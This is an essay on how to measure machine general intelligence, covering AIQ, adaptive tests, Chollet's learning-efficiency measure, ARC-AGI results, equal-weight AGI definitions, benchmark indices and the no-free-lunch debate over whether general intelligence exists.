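Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq ignores observations and usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0) is a form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions when a reward arrives, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

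In episodes of 100,000 turns, with five symbols on the tape, their scores rose in the order just given, from 0 for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness used 10,000 programs for each test, except with MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run. All the learners scored lower in shorter episodes. MC-AIXI's rank also changed, apparently because its complex model takes a long time to learn.

This is the order they expected, which is encouraging. But three of the six agents are versions of Q-learning, so the result is only weak evidence that AIQ can rank very different kinds of agent. BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, and they took this as a hopeful sign that the test doesn't need a special one.

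In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiment with newly generated programs. The table shows each agent's best score in his experiment minus its original score, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 turns | 10,000 turns | 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
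| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The ranking by highest score stayed the same. The differences were small for the four simpler learners, whose scores were mostly in the tens, and larger for MC-AIXI. Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI.

Those settings greatly affect the score. Vadinský tested 840 combinations, which averaged 47.5 in episodes of 100,000 turns. When he grouped them by their settings, the group averages ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. Agents that planned only one turn ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five turns ahead averaged 49.5. An AIQ score therefore applies to an agent with particular settings. Searching for the best settings is also a kind of practice for the test, so testers have to allow each agent a similar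 amount of it to compare them fairly.

The reproduction differed from the original on one point, the effect of the number of symbols. Legg and Veness had found qualitatively the same results with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols. In Vadinský's version, increasing the number of possible actions lowered the scores of every agent except Freq and changed the ranking, with MC-AIXI especially affected. He suggests he may have tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol version.

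Vadinský concludes in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) that AIQ seems reliable but is sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. The differences between agents are also small, so the environments may not be complex enough. Vadinský still calls AIQ the most suitable practical test of its kind at the time in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018).

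### A test that adapts to the agent

AIQ gives every agent the same mix of environments and the same number of turns. The anytime test proposed by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adjusts the complexity of the environments and the time allowed. It should work for an agent of any ability or speed, and give at least a rough score whenever the tester stops it.

The test excludes environments in which the agent can't affect its rewards. After any series of actions, there must be two ways to continue that earn different totals within a set number of turns. A draughts position in which every move loses breaks this rule, unless the scoring makes a slow loss better than a quick one. The environments must also be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop the cap on total reward because they average rewards over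 turns. If the total couldn't exceed 1, the average would shrink towards 0 as the test went on.

They measure an environment's complexity by the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. The test begins with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. In each round, it picks an unused environment at the current level and lets the agent interact until time runs out. If the agent's average reward in that round is R, then

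new level = old level × (1 + R/2)

new time limit = old time limit × 1.5

An average reward of 0.4 at level 10 raises the level to 12, and an average of −0.2 lowers it to 9. If no unused environments remain at a level, the test moves up one level. The final score is the average of R over all rounds.

The size of each change in level prevents a form of cheating. If every failure lowered the level by a fixed step, an agent could score 1 on an easy environment, then −0.01 to return to an easy level, and average about 0.5 without solving anything hard. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5, so the agent needs a reward of about −0.67 to undo the rise, which reduces its average to about 0.17.

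An agent could also cheat by acting quickly at random until it gets a lucky reward and then stopping. To prevent this, the test counts only part of the record of an agent that stops early. If an agent acts ten times in the first second of a ten-second round and then waits, only its first reward counts.

Speed heavily affects the score in a short test. The time limit stays below one second for the first 35 rounds, which together take about three seconds. A person would earn almost nothing in those rounds. The test would reach round 48 after nine and a half minutes. If the person averaged 0.5 in the last 13 rounds and 0 before that, their score would be about 0.14, while a program that averaged 0.5 across all 48 rounds would score 0.5. Testers can start with a longer time limit if they know something about the agent, but it is then harder to compare the scores of agents that started with different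 limits.

### People and a simple program take the same test

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) compares Q-learning with 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department on a simplified version of this test. A companion paper, *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011), assesses Q-learning alone.

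The test had seven environments, with three to nine cells each. Random connections determined where each action led. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells in fixed, repeating patterns. Good left rewards and Evil left punishments. The candidate could see every cell but had to work out which character was which. The number of turns rose from 20 in the smallest environment to 80 in the largest, for a total of 350. The complexity and time limits didn't adapt to the candidate.

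People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols. The researchers avoided signs such as a skull for Evil, which would have given people information that the program lacked. They generated 20 versions of the test and gave each to one person and to Q-learning.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

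Both scored above the 0 that random play would earn, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). With only 20 people, the study could have missed a small difference. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from people being about 0.09 behind to about 0.05 ahead, so a large human advantage on this test is unlikely.

Both also earned less when the patterns of Good and Evil were more complex, which the researchers measured by how far a standard program could compress them. The number of cells had no significant effect. The complexity measure therefore reflected something that made the task harder, even though the overall score didn't distinguish people from a simple algorithm.

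Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude that the test probably isn't general enough. Some details favoured the program. The researchers had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, and it erased its memory between environments, which people couldn't do. But they think the main problem is the choice of environments. Weighting environments by simplicity favours simple patterns and allows little rich interaction, and they would prefer environments that reward social skills and the gradual build-up of knowledge.

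Legg and Veness also blame the environments, but not universal intelligence. The environments came from small random networks instead of a universal machine, and Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

Both explanations assume that a valid test would have put people well ahead. That is reasonable for intelligence in the ordinary sense, but it brings a human standard into a test that was meant to do without one. The result might be correct, and people might be no better than Q-learning at finding arbitrary patterns in an unfamiliar setting with little time. In that case, something other than this skill makes people more capable than Q-learning elsewhere.

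### Sampling games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes drawing environments from a language that can only describe games. If a tester drew programs from an ordinary programming language and assigned parts of memory to input, output and reward, almost none would be games in any meaningful sense. Games usually have clear scores, run quickly and let both weak and strong players make progress.

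The complexity of a game is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its expected running time. A game that takes 1,000 times as long to run is about ten bits more complex. If the game comes with a computer opponent, the opponent's program is part of the description, so a game against a more elaborate opponent has less weight.

The agent has limited time for each game, which it divides between learning and evaluation. Rewards during learning don't count. When the agent decides to switch to evaluation, the game restarts, and the agent's score is its average over the attempts it completes from then on. Counting every attempt would punish agents for exploring, and rewarding improvement would encourage them to play badly at first. Separating learning from evaluation avoids both problems and allows a fair comparison with an agent that reasons from the start and needs no practice.

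The language strongly affects the weights. Describing tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition but only six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. Tic-tac-toe would therefore have far more weight in a test that used Ludi. Schaul and colleagues suggest running several competitions with different languages. A competition could split an existing game, such as Super Mario Bros, into components like enemies, physics and scoring rules, and recombine them to generate new games.

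### Do trivial environments dominate?

The main objection to all such tests is that simplicity weights waste most of the testing time on trivial environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have roughly 95% of the weight, so a random sample would mostly repeat them. Many of the simplest environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does.

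The problem is less severe in AIQ. When Legg and Veness generated 200,000 valid programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. They found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, and many with 30 seemed incomprehensible. But a long program can behave simply, and AIQ doesn't check whether a shorter one would do the same. Vadinský identifies several kinds of program that might reveal little about an agent, including those that give rewards purely by chance and those that replace the agent's action with a random symbol.

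Schaul and colleagues reply that trivial games don't distort the ranking. Every reasonable agent wins the trivial games and every agent loses the impossible ones, so the ranking depends on the other games. If two agents do equally well in 95% of the games, the test needs 20 times as many games as it would if all of them were informative. Needing so many more games is a serious drawback, but it doesn't favour either agent.

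This reply doesn't cover simple environments that still distinguish between agents. Suppose one agent solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above, while another does reasonably well at every level. Simplicity weights would usually favour the first, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that it is more intelligent. Schaul and colleagues defend some preference for simple tasks because we would question the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes. They also point out that complex games are so numerous that their combined weight is substantial.

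Another reply to the objection that simple environments count for too much is to sample by difficulty. The grouping method in AIQ cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%, and shifted testing towards those with 20 to 40 symbols. But it corrects for this when it calculates the score, so simple environments keep their original weight. The method saves time but doesn't answer the objection. The anytime test makes no such correction, so harder environments count for more in its score than they would under simplicity weights.

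The anytime test gives more capable agents harder environments. This need not be unfair to them, because they have to earn positive rewards to reach those environments, and these rewards stay in their average. Since the level is multiplied by 1 + R/2 each round, an agent that climbs from level 1 to level 100 through its rewards alone must collect a total of at least 2 ln 100, or about 9.2, while one that climbs only to level 10 needs at least 4.6. A higher level therefore tends to mean a higher score, though the score grows only with the logarithm of the level.

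The weak point is using complexity to measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that is very simple unless the agent performs one particular sequence of actions, which leads to a complex part. If the sequence has 20 steps with two choices each, an agent exploring at random has about a one in a million chance of finding it. Almost every agent would therefore experience this complex environment as simple.

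### Testing language models

*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, uses algorithmic information theory to test frontier AI models. The test presents problems of increasing complexity and measures abstraction and prediction without relying on questions about human knowledge. It is therefore closer to the C-test than to AIQ, which requires an agent to act and learn from the results.

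Running AIQ on a language-model agent at the scale Legg and Veness used would be slow. A test with 10,000 programs and 100,000 turns each requires a billion actions. At one second per action, that is about 32 years of running time, although a tester could run many programs in parallel. Shorter episodes would take less time, but they could change the ranking, as they did for MC-AIXI.

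## Taking the weights from human tasks

AIQ and the C-test draw their tasks from programs, so the choice of programming language determines what a typical task looks like. An alternative is to take both the tasks and their weights from what people do, want done or can learn. We can at least observe these things, but they aren't the same, and the measures below use different ones.

### Goals an agent can expect to have

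In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked for a definition of general intelligence that avoids both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism". He gave a formal version, "pragmatic general intelligence", in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010).

Legg and Hutter build the task into the environment. Goertzel separates the two, so the same kitchen can be a place to cook and a place to wash up, with a different weight for each. In slightly simplified form, his measure is

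Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent π achieves the goal there. If a household robot spends 80% of its time in the kitchen, and a quarter of its goals there involve cooking, then cooking in the kitchen has a weight of 0.2. A second version also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out.

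With weights like these, a thermostat can get a nearly perfect score, because its only goal is to keep a room at the right temperature. Goertzel therefore measures breadth separately. Roughly, he calculates the share of an agent's total score that comes from each combination of goal and environment, then takes the entropy of those shares. The effective number of tasks uses the same calculation, but on the weights instead of the agent's successes.

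In the example with eight tasks, the specialist and the generalist both average 0.6 if the specialist's favoured task has a weight of 5/9. The generalist's successes are then as spread out as if they came equally from 4.7 tasks, compared with 1.5 for the specialist. Breadth can therefore distinguish between agents with the same average. But it doesn't measure ability, since an agent that scored 0.01 on all eight tasks would be exactly as broad as the generalist. Breadth also depends on what counts as a separate task. A thermostat that works in eight rooms looks much broader than one that works in a single room if each room counts as a separate environment.

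### Chollet's measure of learning

Both of Goertzel's numbers measure what an agent achieves, regardless of how it gained the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring skill in this way, because unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can hardly generalise. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how hard the tasks are to generalise to.

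His formula first sets a threshold of skill, θ, for each task T. A curriculum, C, is a series of training experiences, and only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold count. The measure is

I = average over T in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The sum runs over the successful curricula, and p(C) is the probability of each. The other terms compare program lengths:

- P, for priors, is the share of the information in the task's shortest solution that the system already has before training.
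- E, for experience, is the relevant information that the system receives during training, as a multiple of the length of that solution. Information counts if it is new to the system at that moment, so a system that forgets a lesson has to count it again.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that follows neither from the system's starting state nor from the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples.

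The remaining factor, ω, is the value we place on the task. Suppose three systems all reach a threshold of 0.9 on one task, with ω equal to 1 and a single curriculum each.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| System built with most of the answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

An average of final skill would rank all three equally. Here the slow learner scores half as much as the quick learner because it needed twice as much information in total. The third system needed no more information than the quick learner but had very little left to generalise to.

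The formula counts a bit of prior knowledge the same as a bit of experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) questions how to balance the two, using the example of language. If people are born with a structure for learning language, a child's quick progress partly reflects that structure, and it would be unreasonable to expect a system without it to learn as quickly. The practical question is then which priors are relevant to the skills we care about and general enough to help with skills we can't anticipate. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

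No program can compute these shortest program lengths in general, and they also depend on the choice of a reference machine, which limiting the scope to human tasks was supposed to avoid. Program length also ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation is short, and anyone who knows the rules already has nearly all the information in it, so by this measure a beginner who becomes a grandmaster has acquired almost nothing new.

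### From no free lunch to a human scope

Chollet regards intelligence and its measurement as "inherently tied to a scope of application", and uses the no-free-lunch theorem to support this. An algorithm can do better than chance on average only if it suits the problems it faces, so no intelligence is completely general. He thinks this is true of people too, as does the AI researcher Yann LeCun. For example, people are good at finding short routes through a set of points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that researchers should judge artificial general intelligence over the range of tasks that people can learn, because human intelligence is the only kind of general intelligence we know well.

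The argument for taking the weights from human tasks has two steps. The first is that some problems must count for more than others, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports only this step. Legg and Hutter's weights also meet that requirement, as would weights based on what octopuses do. The second step, choosing human tasks in particular, relies on what we care about and can recognise. Those are reasonable grounds for the choice, but they don't follow from mathematics.

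### ARC-AGI

Chollet also designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a practical approximation of his idea. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after some transformation, and the candidate has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The tasks assume only basic knowledge of objects, agents with goals, numbers and simple geometry. Chollet aimed to hold prior knowledge roughly constant and to present tasks that no one could have practised for.

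The human standard in these tests comes partly from how the designers select the tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people took the private version of the first benchmark. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For the second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but not that a typical person would score 100%, since a task that only two out of ten people solved would qualify.

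ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the candidate has to explore, work out the goal and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results from 3 September for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories.

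| Reasoning effort | Score with Standard harness | Score with Provider Adapter | Approximate cost with Standard harness | Approximate cost with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Effort greatly affects the score when the model has only its notes, but barely changes it when the model keeps its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep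 its reasoning and compress its history.

The right figure depends on what we want to compare. A common harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, whereas a user who can run Astra with its memory intact has good reason to look at the higher score. In Chollet's terms, the harness is part of the system under test. A better memory shouldn't count as a prior, because it isn't knowledge of the games.

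Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) puts the average reduction at 51.7% per level. The number of actions reflects how much experience the model needs during the test. But in Chollet's formula, everything relevant that a system learned beforehand also lowers I, and no one has measured how much of Astra's training would help with games like these. The 99.9% score is therefore strong evidence of skill on unfamiliar games, but it doesn't give a value for I.

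It also doesn't meet ARC Prize's own definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to acquire "*any* skill a human can" as efficiently as a human. That definition sets a worst-case standard over all human skills, whereas the benchmark reports an average over a sample of games. According to Live Science, the organisers caution that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI, since closed and deterministic puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

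### Ten abilities with equal weights

Tasks can also come from the psychology of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts the results of mental tests into a general factor, a set of broad abilities and dozens of narrow ones. The paper derives ten domains from the broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. These are its scores for two OpenAI models, with each domain marked out of ten.

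| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

(The earlier figure of 58% for GPT-5 is Fourati's total for the same test.)

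The theory doesn't dictate the equal weights or even the number of domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a standard list of sixteen broad abilities and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement. The standard list also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, not two. We can recalculate the totals with these and other choices.

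| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| Nine equal domains, with storage and retrieval merged | 28% | 61% | 33 |
| Sixteen equal domains, with a score of 0 on the six physical or sensory ones | 17% | 36% | 19 |
| Half the weight on storing memories, the rest shared equally | 15% | 32% | 17 |
| All the weight on reasoning | 0% | 70% | 70 |
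| All the weight on speed | 30% | 30% | 0 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights ranks it below GPT-4. But the weights do affect how close to AGI GPT-5 is rated, which could be anywhere from 0%, with all the weight on storing memories, to 100%, with all of it on mathematics. The published 57% results from weighting the domains equally.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that equal weights penalize failures equally even when some matter more than others. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories earns nine points from the two abilities, and so does a system with the scores reversed. But Reynolds considers the ability to retain new information from one session to the next essential to general intelligence.

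Changing the weights wouldn't fix this. If storing memories had a weight of 30%, a system that can't store any could still score 70% by getting full marks on everything else. A measure that treats an ability as essential needs either a minimum mark for it or an average that penalises a zero heavily. Reynolds's example is therefore a better argument against adding up the scores than against equal weights.

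The human data are also less helpful than they seem, because psychologists identify broad abilities from differences in people's test results. An ability that almost everyone has may vary little and so get little attention, even if life would be impossible without it. For example, any healthy adult can form new memories, so a test for people doesn't need to check whether they can do so at all.

A different choice of domains can produce a very different scale. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to a single domain for sensing and movement, and the other half to the average of the cognitive domains. It cites evidence that the body is central to human cognition. A system with full marks in every cognitive domain but no ability to sense or move would score 0.5, as would a system with full marks for sensing and movement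 but zero in every cognitive domain.

### Levels and fitted scales

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, compares a system with people who have the relevant skill and assigns it a level rather than a single number. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system has general ability at a given level if it reaches that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

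Percentiles put chess ratings and essay marks on the same scale, but whether a system is expert at "most" tasks still depends on the list of tasks. A system that is expert at six tasks out of ten and below competent at the other four counts as an expert overall. If someone splits one of its weak tasks into three, it is expert at only six out of twelve, which is no longer most of them.

The research institute Epoch AI takes another approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Instead of choosing weights, it fits a statistical model to the results of many AI systems on many benchmarks. Each system has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The predicted score is

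1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steepness of 1, a system two units more capable should score 88%. This makes it possible to compare systems that took different tests without penalizing those that took harder ones.

The benchmarks still have weights, but the data now determine them. If we hold the benchmarks' difficulties and steepness fixed and choose C by least squares, a one-point gain changes the estimate of C most where the curve is steep. At a given α, the change is about 25 times as large on a benchmark where the system scores 50% as on one where it scores 99%. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because ten benchmarks for programming and one for law will produce a scale that mostly reflects programming.

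The model also assumes that a single number, C, can describe a system's capability. It predicts that the system with the higher C will score higher on every benchmark, as long as all the curves slope upwards. A specialist that beats a generalist on one task and loses on seven doesn't fit this pattern, so the index treats its profile as error.

### Rankings that change with the tasks

These choices affect how current models compare on commercial indices. On 30 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On the Vals Index, which weights each field by its sector's share of US economic output, Argon scored 68.9%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% and Astra scored 63.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as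 Gemini 4 Argon leads* (2026). The two indices differ in both tasks and weights, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to either one.

Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon less than a month after Argon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that it scored 59 on the fifth version of the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 57. Artificial Analysis had changed the index's method only a day earlier. According to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* (2026), in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, the new version has a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, although the models had not changed.

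A one-point lead is also easy to reverse by changing the weights. Carbon had the top score on four of the index's nine evaluations, but Tom's Hardware notes that it was weaker at programming than Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's coding tool. If Opus led by ten points on a programming test, it would move ahead overall once just over 9% of the total weight was shifted to that test, taken proportionally from everything in the index.

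### Replacing intelligence with generality

In November 2025, Dhar and colleagues proposed that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind current tests: generality, the aim of doing well across many tasks; stability, the belief that some fixed set of tasks will remain representative; and realism, the belief that success comes from an underlying property called intelligence. They want to keep only generality.

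As part of their case, they compared language models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks with the same models' scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They found that a higher ARC score often didn't go with a higher preference score. This is a good reason not to use ARC as a substitute for testing practical usefulness. But it doesn't show that ARC fails to measure intelligence, because people's preferences may depend on many things besides intelligence.

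The other part is a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One aims for good average performance at all three. Another concentrates on handball and badminton, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, which Dhar and colleagues say can't capture their conflicting demands. Their formal definition of realism doesn't support this claim, because it requires only a list of numbers from which one can work out the robot's performance at each sport. Three numbers, one for each sport, would satisfy it.

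They define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q. They support this definition with a theorem that testing a model on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in the estimate of its average performance by a factor of about √n. With 25 tasks, the error should be about a fifth as large.

That factor is right if the tasks are independent draws from Q, but the error itself is larger than the theorem suggests. Dhar and colleagues conclude that with m questions per task, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), which treats 25 tasks with 100 questions each as 2,500 separate draws. An earlier line of their proof includes another term, proportional to 1/√n, for the differences between tasks, but they drop it without explanation in the final comparison.

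Suppose a model's accuracy averages 50% and varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 25 tasks of 100 questions each, the typical error is about 4 points, but the shorter formula gives about 1. Asking a million questions per task would barely reduce the error, because the evaluator would still have tested the model on only 25 tasks.

In practice, the assumption of independent draws is a bigger problem. The designers of a benchmark pick tasks that are interesting, easy to mark or similar to ones they already have. If the 25 tasks consist of five groups of near-duplicates, they provide about as much information as five tasks, and the typical error is about 9 points. The theorem also holds only if Q stays the same, yet Dhar and colleagues recommend generality partly as a way to handle tasks that change over time. An evaluator can add new tasks, but then the old results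 no longer estimate the new average.

Their proposal is useful because it removes the need to decide what intelligence is, but we still need to choose weights. They ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, and a sample can only be representative of some distribution, so someone has to choose the distribution Q.

### Does a human scope only measure resemblance to people?

One objection to all these measures is that they record how much an agent resembles a person rather than how general it is. A dolphin would do badly on nearly all of them, and an agent that could navigate in four dimensions or recognise patterns in a billion numbers at once would get no credit for those abilities on a test made of human tasks.

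The usual reply is that any measure must have some scope. This is true even of universal intelligence, where the choice of reference machine determines which environments get the most weight. But that is a stronger reason to state the scope than to prefer any particular one. A measure of success over human tasks is sound as long as no one presents it as a measure of success in general.

The objection is also stronger against some human weights than others. ARC Prize selects tasks that people can solve, and Hendrycks and colleagues define full marks by what an educated adult can do. People score at or near the top on both tests, so an agent that far exceeds them can gain little or nothing. Weights based on what people *want done* don't have this ceiling. People value accurate weather forecasts and new medicines, and an agent could get credit for these however far it surpassed an unaided person.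 Goertzel's goals and the economic weights of the Vals Index allow for this, at least in principle.

Those weights have a different weakness. They measure value by economic output, which leaves out unpaid work, so childcare counts when a nursery provides it but not when parents do. The weights can also change because of the agents under test. If AI made legal work much cheaper, the legal sector's share of the economy might shrink, and a model that was especially good at law would then score lower even though its abilities hadn't changed.

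## Whether no free lunch rules out general intelligence

Since every measure of generality needs a scope, some researchers conclude that general intelligence doesn't exist. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun took this view on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (15 December 2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the concept "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and that humans only seem general to themselves. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't keep enough possible continuations in memory.

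Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X later that month that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must in practice specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, because brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

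In the remarks The Decoder quotes, LeCun relied on examples of human limits, while Hassabis brought up the theorem. Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors explicitly used the theorem against definitions of AGI.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's goal. They say that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and that the popular definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. They consider definitions based on human abilities, including those of Hassabis and of Hendrycks and colleagues, inconsistent because these abilities cover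 only a subset of tasks and so aren't general. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which they consider impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing.

One proposed replacement for AGI is superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. It is measured by how fast the system acquires new skills.

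Every agent has a score on Legg and Hutter's scale, and every agent except AIXI can improve its score. The feasibility objection is that only AIXI is sure to reach the top, and no one can build AIXI. This objection applies only if the goal is to reach the top.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to superhuman adaptable intelligence as well as to the definitions it replaces. If all labellings count equally, all learners have the same average error on new cases after any given number of examples, so none adapts faster than the rest. Superhuman adaptable intelligence avoids this problem only because it is limited to tasks with "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave for others to define. Someone defining AGI can avoid it in the same way, by stating which tasks count.

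A measure of learning speed needs task weights too. Suppose one system learns task A in 1 hour and task B in 10, while another takes 5 hours for each. With equal weights, the second is faster on average, at 5 hours against 5.5. If A has 60% of the weight, the first is faster, at 4.6 hours. Chollet's formula was designed to distinguish a quick learner from a system that already knew most of the answer, which speed alone can't do.

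Valuing adaptability is compatible with pursuing AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) presents adaptivity as a stage on the way to AGI, in which systems gradually take over from engineers the job of choosing their settings.

### The argument in steps

An argument from the theorems to the impossibility of general intelligence would go roughly like this:

1. General intelligence means success across all possible tasks.
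2. All possible tasks count equally.
3. If all possible tasks count equally, every agent has the same average success.
4. Agents with the same average success over all possible tasks do equally well on the tasks that actually occur.
5. Therefore, no agent can be more generally intelligent than another in any way that matters.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem well. This contradicts premise 4, and the argument's conclusion depends on every premise.

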